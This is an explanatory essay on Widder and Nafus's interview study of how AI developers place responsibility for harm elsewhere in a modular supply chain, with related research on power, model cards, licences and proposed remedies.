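# Widder and Nafus on "dislocated accountabilities" in the AI supply chain

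## The study and the ideas behind it

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), by David Gray Widder of Carnegie Mellon University and Dawn Nafus of Intel Labs, is an interview study of 27 people who build artificial intelligence. The interviewees readily agreed that AI can do harm, but they usually saw preventing it as the job of someone earlier or later in production. Widder and Nafus call this a "dislocated" sense of accountability. They trace much of it to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that people can use without knowing how they work.

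Many technology companies now have guidelines and checklists for "responsible AI" that ask engineers to consider how their systems might hurt someone. The study starts from the problem that many engineers can't answer this well because they don't know where their systems will end up, except at the few large firms that build and run their own products from start to finish. They write a component and pass it to a customer, who may be several steps away from anyone who uses the result. The AI supply chain is the series of people and organisations whose data, models, code and services go into a finished product. Upstream means nearer the origin of a component, and downstream means nearer the people who use the product or are affected by it.

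### Modularity

The idea of "information hiding" comes from a short paper by Parnas (1972), *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, which compares two ways of dividing up a small indexing program. The program reads lines of text, makes every rotation of each line (moving the first word to the end, then the next, and so on) and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. In the conventional division, each step (reading, rotating, alphabetising, printing) was a module. Every module relied on exactly how the text was stored in the computer's memory, so storing it differently meant changing all of them. Parnas preferred to have a single module store the lines, while the others retrieved what they needed through it, such as the third character of the second word in line five. A programmer could then change the storage without changing the other modules. Each module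 hides one design decision from the rest and reveals as little as possible through its interface, the point where one part hands over to the next.

Parnas expected this to shorten development, because separate groups could work on their modules "with little need for communication". He also defined a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". Responsibility here means only who writes what, and Parnas was worried about code that would be hard to change, not about injury to anyone. Still, this kind of division settles who needs to know what, and it is meant to leave each programmer ignorant of most of the system.

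Ethical problems are harder to address because the useful knowledge is often on the other side of an interface. In *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, a plain-language summary of the study, Widder (2023) gives the obvious examples: whether a dataset someone else collected is biased, and what a customer will do with the finished model.

Widder and Nafus use "modularity" for both the technical practice and the division of labour and beliefs that go with it. They hold that the practice is inseparable from these, which goes well beyond anything in Parnas. They do not deny that modularity helps engineers, but they describe the evidence as mixed. Some studies found modular software easier to repair, while others found that too many small modules cause problems, which some researchers blame on errors at the interfaces.

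Widder and Nafus illustrate the supply chain with a surveillance system that detects people at the perimeter of a power plant. The chain may begin with academics who publish a method for recognising things in images. Other programmers develop the method into a pretrained model, one that has already learned from a large set of pictures, and release it in an open-source library, a collection of code that anyone may use. A systems integrator, a firm that joins parts from different suppliers into a working installation, then trains the model further on site to suit the plant's hardware and software. If the plant has skilled staff, they may adapt it again.

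Widder and Nafus end their example there, but suppose the detector tends to miss people who are crouching, because hardly anyone crouches in the original pictures. The academics could have known what was in the pictures, but they had no power plant in mind. The library's maintainers know how the model scores on standard tests. The integrator knows the cameras, and may have tested the system on colleagues walking along the fence. The plant's guards have a fair idea of how an intruder would move, but all they get from the system is an alarm. At every handover the software works as described, taking in images and returning detected people, but nobody passes on the combination of facts that would reveal the fault.

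### Many hands, and accountability from where one stands

If someone did crawl past the cameras, an inquiry would run into the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of holding anyone to account for an outcome to which many people contributed. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this problem to computing as one of four barriers to accountability. (The others were treating "bugs" as inevitable, blaming the computer, and the industry's ownership of software without liability for it.) In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Moss, Laufer and Nissenbaum explain that the 1996 argument rests on a particular account of blame, in which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through some faulty action. When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to tell whose actions caused it.

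The difficulty arises at four levels, all present in the power plant. No one person in a company makes every development decision. Different groups write the modules, which often depend on outside software. Whole systems depend on other systems, which may be unreliable. Hardware can also fail, so a missed intruder might be the fault of the model, the camera or the connection between them.

Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes this worse because bias can enter with the choice of data and grow later, when developers compare trained models and pick the one that scores best. Many people also work on a pretrained model before it becomes a component in someone else's system. Cooper and colleagues still see tracing a harm back through these stages as a technical challenge that people can address.

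The other idea comes from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who spent twenty years inside a multinational corporation working alongside engineers and product designers. An early version of her argument appeared in a 1994 article, according to the opening note of *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production* (Suchman, 2000). The journal version, *Located accountabilities in technology production* (Suchman, 2002), contrasts three positions a designer can take. In "design from nowhere", anonymous experts deliver solutions to equally anonymous users and lose sight of their own place in the arrangement. In "detached intimacy", designers are deeply involved with their own profession and employer but cut off from outsiders who might challenge them, and in effect they leave responsibility to the terms of their employment. Suchman's alternative is located accountability, in which designers take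 responsibility from within their own position, partial knowledge and working relations, without waiting for a view of the whole.

Suchman accepts the many-hands point almost entirely, writing that "no one of us is responsible for the outcomes of our collective labor", but she rejects its use as an excuse. Borrowing from the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, she argues that a limited view does not relieve anyone of responsibility. Because everyone sees from a particular position, each person has to answer for what they see and, Suchman adds, for what they build. She thinks control over a technology is an illusion that designers should give up, and that they should ask at each turn how to proceed responsibly within the relations they have entered.

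A case from Suchman's own work shows how modest this can be. Her team was designing software for a large law firm, where temporary workers coded documents for a database. The firm's lawyers described the coding as mindless, but the team watched it being done and found that it took a good deal of judgement. Then the firm's director of technology told them, in confidence, that senior management was thinking of sending the work to the Philippines. The researchers had no say in that decision, but they went over their findings with the coders' supervisor, without mentioning the plan, and then argued to management that the firm would lose something of value by outsourcing or automating the work. Suchman did not expect a presentation to settle the matter. The coders kept the work, at least for the time being, and she gives much of the credit to changes they made themselves.

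"Dislocated" is plainly a play on Suchman's "located accountability", which is a proposal about how people should work. Widder and Nafus describe what developers believe while the work is still going on, before anyone asks who is to blame. The developers see that harm is possible but consider it "another person's job to address", and that person almost always sits outside their immediate team. The problem of many hands, by contrast, is chiefly a puzzle for people who look back at a harm and cannot tell who caused it. The two problems can make each other worse, since a chain in which everyone expects someone else to check will produce more of the harms that investigators later struggle to trace.

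### How Widder and Nafus did the study

Widder and Nafus found their 27 participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals from other participants. The participants lived in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included four researchers from three universities, seven contributors to six open-source projects and, if these groups don't overlap, sixteen employees of eight companies, which ranged from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers. Many participants had graduate degrees related to machine learning. Their jobs included machine learning engineer, research scientist, system integrator and project manager. In the summary, Widder gives a wider range of jobs, beginning with data labelers, who tag the examples models learn from, but the preprint's list of jobs does not include them.

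The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewer brought a set of topics but followed up on whatever the participant raised. The central question was which ethical issues people saw as within their ability and responsibility to address. The interviews took place by video or telephone conference and lasted from half an hour to two hours, with most taking about an hour. One participant preferred that the researchers take notes, and a professional service transcribed recordings of the other interviews. For the analysis, Widder and Nafus wrote a descriptive memo after interviews, kept a running memo on emerging themes, and met weekly to discuss them.

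Interviews are a reasonable way to learn how people think about their work. These interviews can establish that the pattern exists, and in quite different jobs, but not how common it is among AI developers at large. The sample is not random, and only one participant was a woman, which Widder and Nafus relate to the imbalance in the AI workforce. They seldom count how many people voiced a given view, though they do note that nearly half brought up privacy laws and similar rules. The interviews also record only what people say they do. Someone who disclaims a duty in conversation may carry it out at work, and it is at least as likely that someone who claims a duty neglects it.

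The lack of a comparison group matters more for the argument about modularity. Widder and Nafus did not compare their participants with, for example, a matched group of engineers who build a whole product for one known user. Without such a group, it is hard to separate the effect of modular software from that of any large division of labour, or from the pursuit of profit, which Widder and Nafus also name as a cause. Readers should also know that Nafus worked for Intel at the time of the study. Intel sells hardware to AI developers, so it is upstream in many AI supply chains. It is some reassurance that the findings are unflattering to suppliers in that position.

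The first preprint appeared on 20 September 2022 and the second a week later, so the interviews took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The participants were talking about technologies such as computer vision and machine translation, at a time when few companies were building products on a general-purpose chatbot model. The journal *Big Data & Society* published the article in June 2023. Quotations from the study, here and below, follow the second preprint.

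In the preprint's abstract, Widder and Nafus call for a shift from "supply chain" thinking, in which developers treat other people's code as inert goods, to "value chain" thinking, in which each party adds something and the additions combine for better or worse. The phrase "value chain" is gone from the abstract of the revised *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, dated 21 June 2023, but Widder pursued the idea in a separate paper with Blair Attard-Frost.

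### The chain as a network

AI production has grown a great deal since those interviews, and a line from upstream to downstream now describes it only roughly. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 major providers of AI models, ran automated web searches for each month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract from the results who supplies, finances, owns or works with whom. By October 2026 they had more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after they dropped those that seldom appeared. They conclude that the supply chain is better understood as a network than as a linear chain. One company may be upstream of another in one relationship and downstream of it in another. The network also contains loops, such as when data from a product's users goes back to improve the model underneath it, and nothing in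 a loop is clearly upstream of the rest.

This does little to undermine the 2022 study, because Widder and Nafus present the line as the way developers picture their own situation and warn that the real connections are often not linear. If anything, the loops make the developers' picture harder to defend, because a company that leaves a problem to those downstream may also be receiving data or money from them. Cen and colleagues cite the interview study when they list accountability among the concerns behind their work, but their map covers organisations, not people, so it cannot show whether developers still reason as the 27 interviewees did. Their sources are mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. The map covers the large model providers best and leaves out private deals.

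## How modular work moves responsibility elsewhere

Developers in the interview study generally believed that they have more control over harm as a component nears its final use, because fewer uses remain possible. Widder and Nafus follow this belief down the supply chain through three participants at different levels, each of whom places responsibility on another part of the chain.

An academic at the top of the supply chain, whose team had worked out a general procedure for optimising machine learning models, called its possible applications "potentially endless". When the interviewer asked whether any of them would worry him, he could think only of "general ways in which you can abuse machine learning", and he did not believe that his procedure added anything to those. Widder and Nafus argue that he contributes quite directly to a harmful system if its builder uses the procedure to make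 it work better, even if he could never have named that system in advance. Another participant high in the chain compared the work to making a machine that a customer buys to make pipe, which ends up as gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said. People who argue that technology is neutral usually compare it to the gun itself, so this comparison puts the developer two steps further back.

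An engineer in the middle of the chain had built machine translation benchmarks and demonstrations from open-source components, for others to use as a starting point for their own services. He disclaimed responsibility both upstream and downstream. The upstream framework was someone else's project, so he said "we are not taking the full responsibility for the framework itself", although he could have checked it for problems or looked for another. His downstream audience cared about speed and accuracy scores, and he did not expect complaints about bias in a demonstration. He knew that translations can be biased, and it bothered him a little that his company's logo would be attached. But he reasoned that any engineer who picked up the work would also know about bias, and that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Widder and Nafus did not think he was making excuses, as he had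 opened the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to help much with research on ethics.

One technical lead worked closer to the end use, at a company that makes virtual-reality software for defence clients. He could describe the product's risks in some detail. Security flaws would make the company look bad, and someone might reverse-engineer the application and insert material that encourages suicide, though he took some comfort from how hard that would be. He distrusted Facebook, whose Oculus headsets and distribution platform the product depended on, and he expected his company to vet its customers. Even so, he was glad that programme managers acted as a "buffer" between engineers and users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Colleagues sometimes pulled him into conversations with customers, which he saw as a flaw in the process that the company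 was working to fix. Under this arrangement, an engineer who might object to training military drone pilots would learn very little about that use of the software.

The technical lead knows the use, the kind of customer and several of the dangers, but he accepts only part of the responsibility. He wants customers vetted and leaves the rest to colleagues in the same firm, so distance from the user cannot be the whole explanation. Widder and Nafus conclude that position in the chain cannot account for the pattern, because people at every position place responsibility somewhere else. They look instead at how companies and research groups organise the work.

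### Division of labour, scale, status and encapsulation

Some ethical work goes undone because nobody is assigned to do it. One participant did no work on responsible AI because he had no hours set aside for it and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. At a different company, software engineers often filled in the ethics assessments, internal forms about a project's risks. A user experience researcher there thought someone who talked to customers might do it better, but said "it was not my role".

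The task can also fall to someone who lacks the knowledge to do it. A student building software to detect cancer did not know what the X-ray machine looked like or how it gathered its information, so he could not judge the limits of his own dataset. Widder and Nafus argue that better documentation would not have solved this, because he was poorly placed to interpret it. Modular work also divides authority. Another participant learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but wished he had been able to take part in it. People who see ethical decisions made this way may understandably hesitate to make claims of their own on a form.

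Widder and Nafus accept that not everyone can do everything, but they find it odd that developers treat a relationship with the people their work affects as another task they can hand to a colleague.

The wish to grow makes such relationships harder to keep. A participant who did user experience work on an open-source machine learning framework knew his current clients and was confident that none of them did harmful things. After the public release there might be 10,000 of them, and he did not see how anyone could track what each was doing. The virtual-reality lead said that someone on his team had met most of their customers in person, but "that doesn't scale". Both saw this as a loss. Others used growth as a reason to leave ethics alone, such as the participant who feared that raising it with every customer would create a "bottleneck" for a company that was already losing customers. Widder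 and Nafus object to the underlying assumption that a supplier can learn a customer's purposes only by knowing the customer personally.

Who does the remaining ethical work depends on status. On one team, a contractor wrote the first model card, a document published with a model that describes its uses, performance, limits and risks. Teams often gave such jobs to contractors because "every task can be a trap", meaning that it might take far longer than expected. One woman felt pigeon-holed into "release steps", the administrative chores that nobody else wanted. Engineers preferred work that led to features customers would see, and they did not think of model cards that way. This can undermine the purpose of a model card, which is to inform the next people in the supply chain about the model, because its author may be a temporary worker who hardly knows the model.

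Engineers do attend to ethical problems that they can "encapsulate", or turn into a bounded task that does not slow the rest of the project. Narrow versions of bias and privacy fit this well. Researchers had published widely noticed measurements of racial and gender disparities in computer vision, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation had given companies set procedures to follow, so an engineer could run a test for bias and complete a form for privacy. These narrow versions leave out how customers use a system. One participant, who did AI research for the military, wanted more discussion of measurable bias inside weapons systems but was less concerned about any bias in how his customers chose whom to target. Widder (2024) later extended the argument in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, warning that model cards and similar practices give authority to whatever people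 can quantify and marginalize lived experience.

### Is modularity the cause?

The interviews had no comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the pattern modularity causes. Widder and Nafus are fairly careful about this, describing modularity as a lens through which developers see profit and the other pressures on them. Later accounts make the causal claim more directly. In the title of his own summary, Widder claims that supply chains "make it easy" to disavow accountability, and Cen and colleagues, citing the study, write that modularity "can diffuse responsibility along the supply chain".

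Some of the study's evidence suggests causes other than technical modularity. Releasing the open-source framework publicly would change its number of users but not its modularity. Programme managers could shield engineers from customers just as well at a company that wrote all its own code. Widder and Nafus can answer that they also use "modularity" for the division of labour, but a broader definition explains less. If the term covers every arrangement that spares one worker from knowing what another does, the claim that modularity narrows what people feel responsible for is nearly true by definition.

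Profit explains a good deal of this. Vetting customers can lose sales, and following up on an installed system costs money. But academics and open-source contributors, who had much less to sell, said similar things. One university participant remarked that conference audiences never asked what ethical steps he had taken: "Usually they just want to see your result." The broader explanation that people attend to whatever their field rewards fits these cases better than profit alone.

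The earlier study *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports that developers who were committed to preventing harm still passed the main responsibility to their users, and typically thought about responsibility in terms of finances, customer relations or the law. One respondent, who worked on AI for healthcare, felt more personally responsible than the others. The study links this to the prospect of physical injury, so how responsible developers feel may depend on the kind of harm as well as on how people divide the work.

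The most serious rival explanation is lack of power, which Widder himself helped to document. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what happened next. The survey ran from May to August 2022 and drew 115 responses, and 21 of the respondents also gave interviews. Respondents averaged 17 years of coding experience. Seventeen respondents wrote about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance.

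Employers sometimes acted on concerns that suited them. When one engineer reported a problem in simulations of construction cranes, the firm investigated and found a data entry error. But on a project that assessed whether properties qualified for insurance, the same engineer was told to round down the properties' GPS coordinates, which would have wrongly denied some people cover. He proposed that the software return a "maybe" for properties near a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Others could not risk resigning, and mentioned families to support, the fear of a bad reference, and American work visas that require people who lose a job to find another quickly or leave the country.

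The insurance engineer knew about the harm, had a remedy and dealt with the client directly, so no interface hid anything from him. His case shows that lack of power alone can leave a harm in place. But he never regarded the harm as someone else's job, which was the attitude at issue in the supply-chain interviews. Recruitment probably explains part of the difference. Widder and colleagues sought out people with ethical concerns, and an engineer who considers ethics another department's business had little reason to reply. For the same reason, they warn that their results cannot show how common any concern is.

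Lack of power may also produce detachment over time. After his defeat, the insurance engineer approached most new jobs "trying to not get too involved", so that leaving would be easier. An interviewer who met him then might well have recorded a dislocated sense of accountability and attributed it to the way he built software. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes research in Oslo that used a 2024 survey of 421 developers. Over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if work put them in a compromising position. The survey does not prove that lack of power leads to detachment, but it fits that reading, because people who feel regret have not entirely persuaded themselves that the harm is someone else's responsibility.

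Reviews of the literature do list these causes separately. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, identifies four barriers to responsible practice: the belief that technology is neutral, lack of power to act, organisational culture, and modularity, which she groups with the problem of many hands and the supply-chain metaphor. Her review is not fully independent support, because it relies heavily on Widder and Nafus for modularity and on Widder and colleagues for power, and the pipe-making comparison appears under neutrality. *No One to Blame* (2026) divides the subject into 20 themes, and supply chains that cross organisations are only one of them. Responsibility can also become diluted among the teams and managers of a single organisation.

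Evidence that would separate these causes is scarce. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of half a decade of empirical research, notes that the studies it covers paid relatively little attention to supply chains. From the available evidence, modularity looks like one of several causes. It may contribute by making it seem respectable to yield to the other pressures, because an engineer who stays out of customers' business for profit or out of fear can also regard doing so as good engineering.

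### When "not my job" is correct

Some of these disclaimers are true. In an interview published by ai@cam (2023), researchers explain that each actor sees a different part of the supply chain, which makes it hard to judge whether a dataset or service suits a particular setting. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) sets out three ways in which a company that uses an AI system can be unaware of a risk. A supplier may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial reasons. The supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from how several components interact, and appear only once the system is in use. The paper then proposes allocating responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

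The interviewees differ considerably by that standard. One, who was building a speech recognition benchmark, could not answer questions about secure storage on a privacy questionnaire because the answers depended on the company's IT support. Widder and Nafus read this as a worrying sign of severed relationships, which seems harsh. If the IT staff know the answers and accept the task, the division of labour is working as it should. The optimisation researcher is largely right about particular applications, since he neither knows of them nor controls them. He could still describe the kinds of misuse that his method would make easier. The student did not understand X-ray machines, but he could have asked a radiographer.

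The translation engineer has a weaker case. He knew about bias, worked with the components himself, and could have tested his own demonstrations or at least attached a warning. The virtual-reality lead's case is weaker still, because much of his ignorance about his users was arranged.

### Parts that connect but do not stay separate

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict the interview study outright. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, they argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity that would let people identify, isolate and correct a fault.

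Their main example is a hypothetical hospital. One company supplies the patient records system, another a model that transcribes what doctors say into those records, and a third a model that uses the records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The transcription company releases an update that is better overall but mistranscribes a few medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The sepsis model then gives wrong risk estimates in some hospitals, doctors respond too slowly to patients in danger, and several hospitals drop the sepsis model, whose maker may not know that the transcription company exists. A hospital that switches to a rival sepsis model may have the same trouble if the rival uses the same transcripts. Each company can plausibly blame another, which Hopkins and colleagues call a "nobody's fault" environment.

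In a companion paper, *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) explain why such faults are hard to trace. They contrast Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined, with a blended soup. When a company fine-tunes a model by training it further on its own data, it gets a new model in which, as with the soup, nobody can easily tell what each ingredient contributed. More than one combination of earlier components could have produced the same final behaviour, so nobody can work out from that behaviour alone which combination did.

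They then show that information degrades as it passes along the chain. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool has to explain its decisions, but the tool relies on other companies' models. Each supplier provides an approximate account of how small changes in its model's input alter the output. The toolmaker combines these accounts by the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the sensitivities of successive stages, and the errors are multiplied along with them. For a single line of *d* models, Hopkins and colleagues prove a bound that can be written as

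E₁ ≤ Cᵈ⁻¹ · E_d + K(1 + C + … + Cᵈ⁻²)

where E₁ is the expected squared error in the final explanation, E_d is the error at the top of the chain, and C and K are constants that depend on the models and the noise in each account. When C is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small neural networks, the combined explanations generally matched those computed from the whole system less closely as the chain became longer or wider.

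A second experiment examined choices that later developers inherit. The researchers trained more than 10,000 models to classify birds in photographs. They first trained base models under fairness constraints of different kinds and strengths, then fine-tuned them. Downstream developers can undo an upstream constraint, but the stronger the constraint was, the worse the trade-off they then face between accuracy and fairness.

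The two claims about modularity are compatible. An engineer can connect AI components without knowing how they work inside, but that doesn't ensure that the results stay the same when one component changes. After the update, the transcription model still produces text and the sepsis model still accepts it. That would have been enough to keep the results the same in Parnas's indexing program, but a learned model's output can keep the same form while its errors change. Widder and Nafus come close to this point when they observe that developers had trouble seeing how the contributions of several parties combine. The developers divide responsibility along the boundaries between modules, but a change in one module can affect the results of others.

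Neither paper by Hopkins and her co-authors is evidence of what developers believe. The hospital is a thought experiment, and the models in the simulations are simple. But the papers do suggest that the disclaimers do more harm than the people who make them suppose. If the parts were truly separable, the translation engineer could leave bias to the client with a fairly clear conscience, since the client could find and fix it in one place. The bird classifiers suggest that the client may be able to correct the bias it inherits only by giving up some accuracy.

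## What still ties developers to harm, and three proposed remedies

The developers who considered harm to be outside their jobs could still recognise it when they stopped thinking as engineers. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus describe how developers remain tied to the people a system affects, despite the division of labour, through customers, reputation, friends and private conscience.

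### Ties that survive

One participant's team was building a product that scans people's bodies to track changes over time. The team held structured sessions to imagine how users might have a bad experience, and changed the design after pilot studies. Widder's later study of 75 technologists, which uses some of the same interviews, gives more detail. A scan can motivate someone, but it can also worsen body image problems, so the app includes a tutorial warning users that the results may shock them. Team members also had their own bodies scanned and told each other how they felt about it. The participant credited these conversations to the team's good relations rather than to anything the company did.

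This works best for harms that users notice and colleagues can experience themselves. The people who volunteer to build a body scanner may not include anyone with an eating disorder, and Widder and Nafus warn that testing a product on oneself may not create much empathy for people who are different. Customer focus also leaves out non-customers. The customer for a perimeter camera is the power plant, and nobody at the supplier has the job of pleasing a passer-by whom the camera wrongly flags.

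Reputation can protect some of these people, because harm to a bystander can still make the news. Another participant's company cancelled a contract with a customer that was using his team's framework in a way the press had widely reported as unethical. He said that the public's view of a company's morals "has a direct impact on your bottom line". But reputation only matters if someone finds out about the harm, usually after it has begun, and news reports may never mention a supplier several steps up the chain. A company can also protect its reputation by talking about ethics. One participant wondered whether executives used "ethical AI" as a buzzword, and another saw it as a way to get a first sale.

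Friends and relatives are harder to satisfy. A developer of a general-purpose framework found it awkward to say that he worked in AI because people would bring up killings by drones. "You can't say it's not true because it is true," he said. They didn't accept the framework's generality as an excuse, but they couldn't tell him who was using it, and his employer may not have told him either. A participant who didn't know whether the US Army used their framework described not knowing as a burden and wanted the company to tell its engineers where their software goes.

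In the last case, a computer vision team quietly refused a project. The team usually automated quality control, but a client asked it to track the actions of garment workers, which the client called "object tracking". One engineer watched the training videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would record a worker's break as doing nothing. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they kept giving it low priority until the client withdrew.

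She may have been the only person who looked at the videos, so the outcome depended on her happening to have that task. Widder and Nafus describe the resistance as soft, because it consisted of individual inaction. The account doesn't mention anyone telling the client or the employer what was wrong with the project. The client could take it to another supplier, and the employer could accept a similar one.

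### Three remedies

Widder and Nafus propose three ways forward, which differ in how much of modularity they keep.

| Remedy | What changes | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work within modularity | Managers give each ethics task to a named role, and each holder of a model adds to its card | Easy to adopt, because growth and the division of labour stay as they are | Harms that fit nobody's task fall to regulators, journalists and academics |
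| Strengthen the interfaces | Customers question suppliers, contracts carry obligations, and staff discuss incidents openly | Builds on existing ties and lets wider norms form | Slows misuse without stopping it, and gives the people harmed no assured voice |
| Reject modularity | Developers build with a particular community for a particular use | Makes harm less likely and the result better suited to its setting | Slow, hard to fund, and still dependent on other people's tools |

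**Working within modularity.** A model card is usually like a nutrition label, written once for no particular reader. Widder and Nafus suspect that it appeals to people partly because it makes the matter seem settled. They propose that the card travel with the model, so that each holder can add what they know about its flaws and uses. In the power plant example, the library's maintainers could record that few people crouch in the original pictures, and the integrator could add that nobody had tested for it. A manager would decide which parts belong to developers and which to sales, legal or user experience staff. Developers could then ignore everything outside their part, which Widder and Nafus admit is an ironic way to improve responsibility.

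Widder and Nafus also object that this remedy has no obvious place for the people a system harms, and that treating those people's participation as one more module might offend them. Problems that staff can't raise openly would stay hidden. Naming the contractor who fills in the card would not give that contractor more knowledge of the model. An engineer in Widder's later study disliked model cards because they were "subjective" and another person might answer the same questions differently. His team was building tools to fill them in automatically, but an appendable card is useful only if people in different positions write different things on it.

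One proposed remedy is to strengthen the interfaces between customers and suppliers. Customers could routinely ask suppliers for a model card, and ask whether people consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it earned a decent wage. Widder and Nafus think that just asking helps, because the supplier has to acknowledge its part and can see that customers value ethics work.

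Widder and Wong (2023), in *Thinking Upstream*, compare this with the history of Nike. When photographs from the early 1990s showed children sewing its running shoes, Nike at first disavowed the conditions in its suppliers' factories, but public pressure later led it to accept responsibility for them. In 2023, critics pointed out that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour filtering traumatic content for ChatGPT, and OpenAI replied in part that a subcontractor managed their pay and mental health care. The comparison suggests that a company's customers and the public can stop accepting this kind of reply. The workers may not benefit, though, since the company can also drop the subcontractor. Ahmad (2026), in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, describes how more than 1,000 Kenyan data workers suddenly lost their jobs after Meta ended its contract with the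 labelling firm Sama.

Since many customers won't ask, Widder and Wong look to government buyers, which lawmakers can require to be choosy. They also relay the objection that documents may do little to discipline suppliers in such a messy market. Existing law only partly helps customers. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examines more than a dozen enacted and pending laws on supply-chain checks and finds notable gaps in how they cover AI companies.

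Contracts could turn a supplier's answers into obligations, but the stronger party can also use them to shift responsibility to the other. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), an analysis of the terms of service for AI coding assistants, concludes that developers own what the assistants produce and are responsible for checking it. Widder and Nafus also want companies to talk openly with their developers about failures beyond the few famous ones. However, they cite a study of startups in which founders had to hide their ethics work from investors, who did not want anyone admitting limitations.

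Developers can act more directly at an interface through design. One participant's team supplied tools for face detection, which checks whether a picture contains a face. With a little more work, a customer could have used them for face recognition, which identifies whose face it is. The team removed the parts that made this too easy. The participant knew that anyone could still train a recognition model, but only with more effort. Some open-source developers similarly try to create legal obstacles, with licences that forbid harmful uses.

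Widder and Nafus accept that friction will deter a casual user more than a determined one. Their deeper worry is that companies might get better at acknowledging ethical problems while still leaving them for later.

The most radical remedy is to reject modularity by collapsing the supply chain as far as possible and building with the people who will live with the result. The main example is a project by the anthropologist Mary Gray with community health workers in North Carolina, who were trying to make vaccine access fairer for Black and Latinx communities. Gray's team listened to them in weekly meetings for 19 months and biweekly meetings for another six, and together they produced a digital patient intake form. An off-the-shelf form would have been far quicker, but Widder and Nafus see the relationship as the aim and accept that such a project may end without anyone building AI.

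Widder and Nafus acknowledge that the work is slow and has no standard process, and that venture capitalists will complain that it doesn't scale. A community group would still need compilers and code libraries, some of them from companies whose conduct it objects to. The example, an intake form, is also much smaller than a translation model, and no community group could train a large model from scratch this way. The remedy seems best suited to the last stage of the chain, where someone decides whether a particular clinic or school needs a system at all.

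### What happens to cards, policies and licences

The first two remedies rely on documents that pass from one holder to the next. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters. As of 11 January 2026, 99.6% of the 500 had a model card and 85.0% had an explicit licence. Safety-specific fields appeared for 75.2%, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the supplier forbids or restricts.

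Chae and colleagues did not count Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Counting it would nearly double the share of the sample with a policy, to about 40%. Leaving it out is sensible for this purpose, since a developer who reads everything that comes with a Qwen model would not learn that the policy exists.

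Popularity doesn't bring better documentation either. Chae and colleagues counted words related to safety and governance in each card, and download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation. Who developed the model mattered much more, with Meta and Google using more of this language than most. This is discouraging for the idea that customers will reward careful suppliers, although all 500 models were already popular, so the study can't compare them with obscure ones.

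Word count is also a poor measure of whether a card is useful. Chae and colleagues complain about warnings that a model "may generate harmful content" with no description of what was tested. Closer readings of smaller samples also find gaps. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 popular cards discussed intended use, limitations, risk or misuse. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) analyzed 100 cards and found that roughly 60% mentioned unsuitable uses. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) found that developers mostly wrote about capability and reliability, and neglected fairness, explainability and users' autonomy.

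Those studies look at cards one at a time. The appendable card would need each holder to keep the existing text and add to it, but the evidence suggests that cards tend to get shorter as models are passed on and altered. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where a "child" is a model that someone made by altering a "parent". The parent's card was on average about twice as long as the child's, a difference of around 5,000 characters. About 30% of the cards for derivative models contained phrases such as "automatically generated". Length is a rough measure, since a short card may be adequate if it sends readers to the parent's card. But the child's developer, who knows what changed, often writes little about it.

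Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child models had different licences in about 15% of 320,065 pairs, and that the changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the terms. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions.

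The loss is greater when a model goes into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application dropped restrictive terms in favour of a permissive licence. Licences written for machine learning models, which often restrict use, were kept in only 0.4% of cases. Many applications probably fetch the model from Hugging Face when they run, without redistributing it, so a missing licence is not always a breach. But a developer who reuses the application's code will see no sign of the original restrictions.

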